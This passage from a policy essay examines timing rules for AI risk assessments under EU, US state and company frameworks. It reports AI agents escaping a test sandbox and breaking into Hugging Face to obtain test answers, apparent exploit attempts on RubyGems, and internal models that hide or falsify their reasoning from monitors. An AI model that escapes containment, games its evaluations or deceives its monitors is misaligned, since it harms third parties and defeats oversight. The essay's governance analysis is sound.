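| Illinois: framework review | Company | 1 year | Criteria in the framework | Developer | Within the year | January 2028 |
| Illinois: transparency report | Model | None | New or substantially modified model | Developer | Before deployment | 2027 or 2028 |
| Illinois: internal-use summary | Company's use of its models | Periodic | None | No trigger | As scheduled | January 2027 |
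| Illinois: independent audit | Company | 1 year | None | No trigger | Within the year | January 2028 |
| Illinois: incident report | Incident | None | Critical safety incident | Developer | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| US federal access | Model | None | Planned release | Not public | Up to 30 days before release | Yes, but voluntary |

Every yearly interval in the table applies to the company as a whole. For individual models, lawmakers mainly use event triggers, and the only fixed interval is the EU's six months. When a trigger requires judgment, the developer almost always makes that judgment.

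### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The AI Office couldn't enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers protect models from theft, how much access outside evaluators get, and how developers monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't mention whether developers update their Model Reports on time, but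 the requests may still have covered this, since Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties.

Incidents seem to have prompted the closest scrutiny so far. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

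The investigation may also test whether the Act applies before a model's release. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have trouble enforcing the earliest parts of the Code, even against developers that signed it.

Staffing will limit how closely the AI Office can check any of this. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. They drafted the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. If ten developers each released a new leading model every eight weeks, the AI Office would receive about 65 new Model Reports a year, not counting updates.

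### Objections about burden

Industry usually objects that these duties take too much time. A developer that releases a new leading model every eight weeks would write six or seven Model Reports a year and about as many transparency reports for California. It might also have to send California four internal-use summaries, and it will have to prepare for a yearly audit in Illinois. Some of the people who write these documents probably also test the models.

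Much of the work overlaps, though. The EU Code lets developers reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still hold, and California lets them include a transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card they often publish with a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. California can also accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

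A better objection to tying assessments to releases is that a team under commercial pressure may rush an assessment that has to be ready on launch day. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, cite METR's argument that periodic reports save time and avoid this incentive. They think periodic reporting becomes more attractive as regulators pay more attention to unreleased models, which have no launch date to use as a trigger.

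Periodic reports alone would leave a gap, because a developer could release a much stronger model the day after sending one. The EU Code therefore still requires an assessment before release, but it gives developers more time to write the full report, which they can submit up to three weeks after release.

Short deadlines for reporting incidents can also pull people away from fixing the problem. In such cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice at first and a fuller report after the developer has resolved the incident. The EU Code already partly does this, since its first report can leave out the analysis of causes.

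### Objections to triggers that developers judge

Critics object that a developer can avoid a duty by deciding that nothing serious enough has happened. The best evidence on this comes from incidents in 2026, because outsiders learned about events whose seriousness the developers had to judge.

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The agents escaped their closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

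Arnold and Llerena doubt that US state law would have required OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

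Each of those conditions is debatable. The agents may have hidden what they were doing, or may just have used every available means to solve the task. The test was meant to measure hacking skills, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to show, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer often has to investigate to know whether these conditions hold. The report is supposed to produce that information, so the trigger for reporting shouldn't depend on it.

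The EU trigger is broader. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required this report, though the Act may not cover future incidents. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, still complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

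In another case, however, OpenAI filed no formal incident report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had apparently tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit.

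This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a rule. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, and infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The Code's five-day limit for a serious breach starts only when the developer knows, or has reason to suspect, that its model was involved in one. If the developer concludes that no serious breach occurred, the five days never start, much as a bank's 30 days don't start until it determines that a change is material.

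Defenders of self-judged triggers can reply that the developer usually knows first and understands the model best, and that a regulator with 36 evaluators can't follow every training run. The EU rules also make honest reporting a little easier, because under the Code reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission has published a standard template for reports, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

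Those replies justify letting the developer judge first, but not letting it be the only judge. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models itself, so it can form its own view of incidents it hears about. A lower reporting threshold would help more with changes that never become public. Arnold and Llerena suggest that reports could cover anything unexpected, any sign of advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or any failure of safety or security, even if nobody was hurt. They would set broad triggers for reports that take little work and narrow triggers for more demanding ones. A developer would then send more reports that turn out not to matter, but it would have fewer difficult questions to settle first.

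## Timing rules that AI developers set for themselves

Anthropic has changed the timing of its risk assessments several times since 2023 and has usually explained why. This makes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from AI, the best-documented trial of timing rules at an AI developer. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, so the company sets its own deadlines and can move them.

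In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Timing mattered a great deal because if a test came too late, the company could train a model past the point where it had promised to stop.

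### Effective compute and the three-month clock

The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a round of tests after every fourfold rise in *effective compute*, and at least every three months. Effective compute accounts for both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, so a developer that doubles both has quadrupled its effective compute. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a *K*-fold rise as one in which a newly pretrained model does as well on relevant tasks as the older model would have done with *K* times the training compute.

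If effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, a trigger set at a *K*-fold rise fires every

ln *K* / ln *G* years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses 9-fold annual growth in effective compute as an illustration, with computing power and efficiency each growing threefold. At that pace, effective compute reaches the fourfold trigger about every 7.6 months, so a three-month interval always ends first. If progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, so that one year brought as much as two years had before, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and reach the trigger every 3.8 months.

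Anthropic needed a rule based on months elapsed because effective compute describes only the pretrained model. Further training, better prompts and new tools can add abilities afterwards, and Anthropic had no good measure of how much they add. Only the time-based rule would trigger an assessment of a model like OpenAI's o3, whose extra abilities barely showed in pretraining loss.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model had to be far enough from a dangerous level that it wouldn't get there even with six times the effective compute. If a model just passed, its effective compute could increase fourfold before the next test, and the model would still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. In practice, Anthropic couldn't predict the buffer with any confidence, and in 2024 it replaced the figure with informal forecasts.

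### The round that ran three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had completed its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended, and says the extra days let its teams get better at drawing out what the model could do. The new version of the policy clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months.

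Anthropic gave a broader reason in the policy's changelog. It said the three-month interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. That is easy to believe, because Anthropic's later target for a full round of testing was about a month, and a month of testing every three months would take up a third of the year.

The same review partly supports the complaint about quality. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic didn't attribute these omissions to the deadline, and it judged that none of the shortfalls had made its models much riskier.

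Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six a month after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index has since more than doubled in pace, so six months now brings a gain of 7 points, compared with 1.5 points in three months at the old rate. Anthropic's own speed-up seems to have started only in late 2025, so its models probably improved less between assessments at first than those figures suggest. But the company chose the longer interval because of how long good testing takes, and the rule has no provision for shortening it if models start improving faster.

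### What the 2024 rule got right

Anthropic's 2024 rule compared each model with a fixed baseline, the last model that had gone through a full assessment. Most insurance triggers have no fixed baseline. Anthropic first made the comparison in a quick preliminary check. A full assessment followed if the model was "notably more capable", meaning that effective compute had risen fourfold or six months of later improvements had accumulated. Because the baseline was fixed, a series of small improvements would eventually add up to a fourfold rise. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time.

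Under the rule, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and strengthen its safeguards. If a model was only just below the threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until the stronger safeguards were ready.

The thresholds themselves became harder to judge. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling it out was getting difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and had promised a report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model works against the people using it) for every later frontier model clearly more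 capable than that one. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after the model's release. Whether a model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 is much easier to judge than whether it can replace a junior researcher, and the promise meant that such a model would get a report even if Anthropic wrongly decided it was below the researcher threshold.

### A report every three to six months

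Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced the whole system and introduced the *Risk Report*, which assesses the risks of the company's models taken together. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and deliberately doesn't tie it to releases. The report covers all public models and any internal models that could pose significant risks beyond theirs. At a minimum, that includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement.

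Between reports, either of two events triggers an update on a single model. The table compares these triggers with the 2024 rule, which stayed in force until February 2026.

| Rule | What Anthropic watches | How large a change counts | Who judges | How soon | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: effective compute | Performance of the pretrained model | Fourfold since the last full assessment | Anthropic | Ideally about a month | Full assessment, and stronger safeguards if it can't show the model is below a threshold |
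| 2024: clock | Later training, prompting and tools | Six months' worth | Calendar | Ideally about a month | The same |
| Version 3.4: Risk Report | All public models and some internal ones | No threshold | Calendar | Every 3 to 6 months | Published report |
| Version 3.4: public model | Capability of a newly released model | "Significantly more capable" | Anthropic | At release, with no number of days | Published analysis |
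| Version 3.4: internal model | Risks from misalignment or automated research | "Significantly exceed" earlier models' risks | Anthropic | 30 days after it determines this | Published analysis |

The internal trigger has the same weakness as the 30-day deadline for US capital plans, since the count starts only when the company reaches its own conclusion. Anthropic could use a powerful model for months while still deciding. A later check partly makes up for this. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must review the decisions it has made since the last report to use riskier models internally, and discuss whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned.

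Version 3 also dropped effective compute as a trigger. The 2024 rule could apply while a model was still in training, whereas the new rules apply from deployment, whether public or internal. The August 2026 Risk Report includes a section on how Anthropic reviews models before internal use, but the policy's timing rules don't require Anthropic to publish anything about these reviews.

### The coverage date and the moving baseline

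Anthropic revised version 3 of its policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, is the newest listed on its policy page, which Anthropic last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover every model that was public when the report was published. A model released the week before had to be included, even if that meant rewriting the analysis at the last minute. Version 3.4 introduced a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication, and the report now describes the company's models and activities as of that date. Anthropic explained that it wants these reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to stay applicable for several months, which is hard if staff must keep adding recent changes at short notice.

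If Anthropic keeps to its schedule, with six months between assessments and a one-month delay before publication, the latest public assessment is never more than about seven months old. Its average age is four months, a third of the average for the Federal Reserve's stress test. But the frontier time horizon more than triples in seven months if it doubles every 130 days.

Version 3.3, in May, also changed the comparison that triggers an off-cycle update. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to make one if a new public model was significantly more capable than any model in the most recent Risk Report. The comparison is now with all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analyzed in public, which can include analysis in a system card. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, so the baseline can rise each time.

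Anthropic's releases in spring 2026 show how much this can matter. The February Risk Report covered Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release date | ECI points above Opus 4.6 | ECI points above Anthropic's previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 7.5 | 4.8 |

Fable 5 would probably count as significantly more capable on either comparison. But if Anthropic compared each model only with the one before, a longer run of steps like the first two might not count as a significant increase. An insurer can miss the same kind of drift by comparing each month only with the previous one.

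The damage is limited because a model enters the new baseline only after Anthropic has published an analysis of its risks. Someone who reads every system card should therefore have reasonably current information on each model, though it will be scattered over several documents. Anthropic must then combine this information in the next Risk Report within six months, whether or not any single step was significant.

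### The published record

Anthropic's first risk report of this kind, a pilot covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, found that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October, a month after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly more capable model. The pilot report allowed for newer models by claiming to apply also to future models within a stated scope. Such an assessment expires when a model goes beyond the scope, rather than on a fixed date, so it only works if someone checks each new model against the scope.

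The record since then looks like this:

| Date | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | Sabotage risk report | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report under version 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, for risks from automated research |
| 8 May 2026 | METR's review of that report's section on automated research | The same models |
| 14 August 2026 | Second Risk Report | Models as of 15 July 2026 |
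| 5 November 2026 | METR's review of that report's section on automated research | Models as of 15 July 2026 |
| 9 November 2026 | System card | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic describes the February report as the first under version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February. The second report came 171 days after that date, about ten days before the six-month limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August report covers the period to 15 July, so Anthropic also used the full 30 days between coverage date and publication. One cycle is too little to tell whether Anthropic will regularly publish this close to its deadlines.

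Between the two reports, three models in turn became Anthropic's most capable to date. No Risk Report covered Fable 5 for more than two months after its release. Off-cycle updates are supposed to fill that gap, but outsiders can't easily count them because Anthropic can publish the analysis in a system card without labeling it as an update.

By 14 August the new report was also missing a model, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 after the coverage date. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a coverage date one month back would have seemed fine a year earlier but now feels like quite a while. The omission was probably minor, as Opus 5 scored slightly below Anthropic's existing record. The report did cover an unreleased model, identified only as Model 2, which a rule tied to releases would have left out. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test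 of whether AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, well above Mythos 5 at 50.3 percent.

Regular reports also set a date by which a company has to revise its earlier conclusions. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, and so downgraded its February verdict. It also disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, nearly twice the longest interval between reports. A reporting deadline forces a company to reveal what it knows, but doesn't help it notice a fault sooner.

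### How long outside review takes

Outside reviews have taken longer than the reports. Under Version 3, Anthropic asks formal external reviewers to comment publicly within a target of 30 days after receiving a report. Such a review is required only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. Other reviews can be voluntary or requested by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board.

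METR (2026) published its review of the February report on 8 May, 73 days after version 3 took effect. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the report's survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. By the time the review came out, the model was no longer Anthropic's newest, since Opus 4.7 had been released three weeks earlier. METR noted that neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable.

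The gap was longer for the August report. METR's review, which gave readers of the public report their first independent opinion, appeared 83 days after publication and 113 days after the coverage date. METR had studied a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data, which takes time.

### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November 2026

In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

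Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, in a way likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it again on 8 July, one week before the coverage date of the August report. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't met if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained the change and conceded that the threshold had been hard to define. But it was redefining the threshold while its models were close to it, and METR later thought they might already have crossed it.

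Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two versions of the company's prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares to the public. In the first, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, filed on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the one in the system card is about a single model and the one in the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research.

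The off-cycle rules don't fit this kind of change well. Both triggers depend on a particular model that is more capable or riskier than earlier ones. A conclusion about the overall pace of research isn't about any one model, so on a plain reading it doesn't start the 30 days. The next Risk Report has to cover it, but under the six-month limit that report isn't due until 14 February 2027. The public learned of the change in November because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had to update its prospectus. A company with no plans to go public would not have had to do this.

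On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that CEO Dario Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. During such a pause, few releases can activate the off-cycle trigger for public models. If Anthropic keeps building stronger models for its own use, the public depends on the internal trigger, which Anthropic judges, and on the Risk Report, which comes out regardless. This is a good reason not to tie every assessment to a release.

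### Reactions to the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because of a concern about competitors that had little to do with timing. The earlier policy committed it to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In version 3, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It therefore separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also found its older lists of required safeguards too rigid. In Anthropic (2026), the announcement of version 3.0, it promised more transparency and accountability in its decisions.

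The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He considers flexibility the new policy's basic design principle. This criticism is half right about timing. The duty to publish became firmer, because the earlier policy had no regular public report covering all the company's models together, and outsiders can easily check whether one has appeared within six months. But the consequences of an assessment became weaker. Under the 2024 rule, a bad result meant stronger safeguards or limits on training and deployment. Under version 3, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, and the report must explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though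 it remains free to pause at other times, as it did with releases in November.

METR's argument for periodic reports also supports the new schedule. Under version 3, a third party also reviews about once a year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could ask when Anthropic first had evidence that an internal model was significantly riskier, and compare that with the date of its official determination.

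### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both started with compute triggers like Anthropic's. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The formula for effective compute shows how far apart these triggers are in time:

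| Trigger | Interval if effective compute grows 9-fold a year | Interval if it grows 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023 and 2024) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both dropped their numerical timing rules in 2025, and either may have changed its rules again since. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required an assessment before any new or updated deployment that had a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless existing safeguards already addressed it. OpenAI judged which deployments qualified. They included major internal agents and significant changes to how people could use an existing model, such as releasing its weights. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models "regularly"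 and to test any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It gave no interval, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a test was late.

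## Which changes in an AI model should restart an assessment

A release affects risk only if it changes something the last assessment relied on, and many such changes happen between releases. Developers and lawmakers often tie assessments to releases anyway, because a release is public and has a date.

### Four kinds of change

The risk from an AI model depends on what it can do, who uses it and with what access, and how well its safeguards work. An assessment can also go out of date when people learn something new about a model that hasn't changed.

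Suppose a million people use a model, one of them seriously tries to get its help with an attack, and the safeguards stop 99 percent of such attempts. If *n* is the number of attempts and *q* is the chance that any one of them gets past the safeguards, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 1 percent here. If the model gains 100 times as many users and the same share of them have bad intentions, there will be 100 attempts, and the chance rises to 63 percent. If the number of users stays the same but someone finds a trick that works one time in five, it rises to 20 percent. New abilities matter in a different way, because they add attacks that the model couldn't have helped with before.

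Suppose a better test shows that the safeguards had always stopped only 90 percent of attempts. The chance of an attempt getting past them was then 10 percent all along, and the assessment was already wrong when the developer signed it.

One event often changes several of these things together. Releasing a model's weights, for example, widens access and lets people remove the safeguards. Greater capability can also weaken a model's safeguards. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. A monitoring system that hasn't changed since last year may therefore catch less.

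Developers also learn about these changes in different ways. A developer knows when it adds a tool, and it can see from its records how many people use the model. It may learn of a new way to bypass its safeguards from an outsider, perhaps after many other people already know about it.

### Three wordings and seven hard cases

The table applies three triggers to changes that have no obvious release date. California's applies to a "new or substantially modified" model. The EU Code's applies when the case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined." Anthropic's applies when a public model is "significantly more capable" than those Anthropic has already analyzed. The table's answers are the most natural readings of these triggers, but a lawyer could contest several of them.

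| Change | Kind of change | "New or substantially modified" | "Materially undermined" | "Significantly more capable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights get new tools | Capability | Only if the developer's framework counts tools as a modification | Yes, if the effect is material | Unclear, since there is no new model |
| The model uses more computing power per answer | Capability | Probably not | Yes, if the effect is material | Unclear, for the same reason |
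| Users rise from 1 million to 100 million | Access | No | Probably | No |
| Someone publishes a new way round the safeguards | Safeguards | No | Yes, if the case relied on those safeguards | No |
| The developer releases the weights of a model it already sells | Access and safeguards | Probably not | Yes, before the release | No |
| The company uses a model only internally | Access | No | Disputed | No, but a separate trigger may apply |
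| A better test reveals abilities the model always had | Knowledge | No | Yes | No |

The EU wording covers most of these cases because it refers to the developer's argument for accepting the risk. Anything that weakens that argument counts, even if the model hasn't changed. The other two wordings describe the model itself, so they don't cover changes in the world around it.

The European Commission's Code mentions material changes in use, and an appendix lists the number of business users and end users among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with the release strategy and how easily someone can remove a model's guardrails. The Code doesn't explicitly require a new assessment when the number of users grows, but a developer that ignored a hundredfold rise would have trouble reconciling that with the appendix.

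The open release of weights is probably the most serious gap in the California wording. Under the California Legislature's definition of deployment, a developer that already sells access to a model has deployed it. If the developer later lets anyone download the same weights, it deploys the model more widely, but the model is neither new nor modified. The release is irreversible, so a report afterwards can't do much good.

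Under Anthropic's wording, most of these changes would wait for the next Risk Report, which is at most six months away. Anthropic also generally reports changes in its own safeguards in the next Risk Report, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That is reasonable for small changes, but not for a bypass that works reliably, since people can use it the same day.

The disadvantage of a wide trigger is that nearly anything could undermine an argument a little, so the EU rule depends heavily on how the developer interprets the word "materially". The California and Anthropic wordings also require judgment, but outsiders can at least see that a model has been released and ask why no report came with it.

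### Abilities that appear after training

There is good evidence that a model can become much more capable with little or no new training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it better, or having it produce several answers and choosing the best. It converts each gain into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any additional training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

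The models in that review are now old, and it drew on published results rather than new experiments. But the comparison shows that a trigger based on training compute can miss large improvements. A single technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would have exceeded Anthropic's old fourfold limit on effective compute, but it would not have been counted because the measurement covered only the pretrained model.

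The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports newer figures on hacking in *More compute, more capability*. AISI varied how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) each model could use per task. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 4 hours. For the best current models, the same increase in tokens raised the length of tasks they could complete at that success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

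AISI earlier estimated, using the small budget, that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sixfold gain like the first one would take about a year, so a developer could get the equivalent of a year's progress by letting an unchanged model work longer. With the large budget, the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper, so the estimated speed of progress also depends on the budget the tester allows.

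The gain is much smaller on some other tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than testers usually allow:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
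| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because testers already use large token budgets there. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped, even though the usual budget is tiny.

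AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. If so, tests with small computing budgets are most misleading about hacking, where a wrong result could do the most harm. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on short hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. No model finished a longer simulated attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that this attack would take an expert about 20 hours.

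The developer doesn't fully control this kind of change, because customers can also spend more on a task. Reaching a given level of performance also gets cheaper every year. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one capability index falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold if one set of outliers is left out and the estimates are weighted differently. Much of that decline comes from newer and smaller models, so the cost of running any one model falls more slowly. Still, a capability that only a government could afford in January may be affordable for a criminal group a year or two later.

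It seems better to test a model at a large budget from the start, and record how its results change as the budget grows, than to reassess after each of these increases. This is consistent with the EU Code, which calls for developers to put at least as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as a likely attacker would. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for tests that understate what the model can do. With this approach, higher spending calls for a new assessment only if it goes beyond the range the developer tested, or if results were still rising steeply at the end of that range.

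### Models that stay inside the company

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, predicted that developers would deploy the most advanced AI systems inside their own companies first. That prediction has held up well. The report also found hardly any governance of such internal use, though California and the EU have since adopted rules that partly cover it.

Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees want to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test scores, so it is hard to tell how large the gap is. But there is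 some public evidence that the gap is real. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that its responsibility starts in training. If that is right, an assessment at release comes too late for some of the risk.

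Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal use can be riskier than public use of the same model. Staff often work with versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that developers train to comply with any request. These models may also have access that no customer would get, such as permission to change the company's code or start training runs. The same weights can therefore need two assessments, because an assessment of customer use may reveal little about the risks of staff use.

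It is also hard to say when internal use begins. A few researchers try out a model, a team starts to rely on it, and someone connects it to other systems, all without anyone announcing a deployment. California requires developers to explain how they review risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define the word. They also note that the state has no independent way to check the summaries it receives.

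EU law is less settled. Kwon and Casper read one of the AI Act's recitals as covering most internal models in practice, because it treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into use. Yet they expect the AI Office to see mainly the company's general framework for such models, since the Code requires a Model Report only when a model goes on the market. If their reading of the recital is correct, a developer arguably has to submit a Model Report even for a model it uses only internally, though nobody seems to have tested this yet.

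Anthropic's rule that a Risk Report must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research is more concrete. It applies based on what the model is doing, so the company can't avoid it by calling the model an experiment. But a model could do a lot of damage with a human nominally in charge, and Anthropic's wider test for internal models again depends on judgment.

### Five updates of 10 percent

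Internal models also change more often than public ones, because no customers need a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, with more training, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be very different. If the company judges each change separately, it can honestly call each one immaterial, so the choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for an insurer whose exposure grows slowly.

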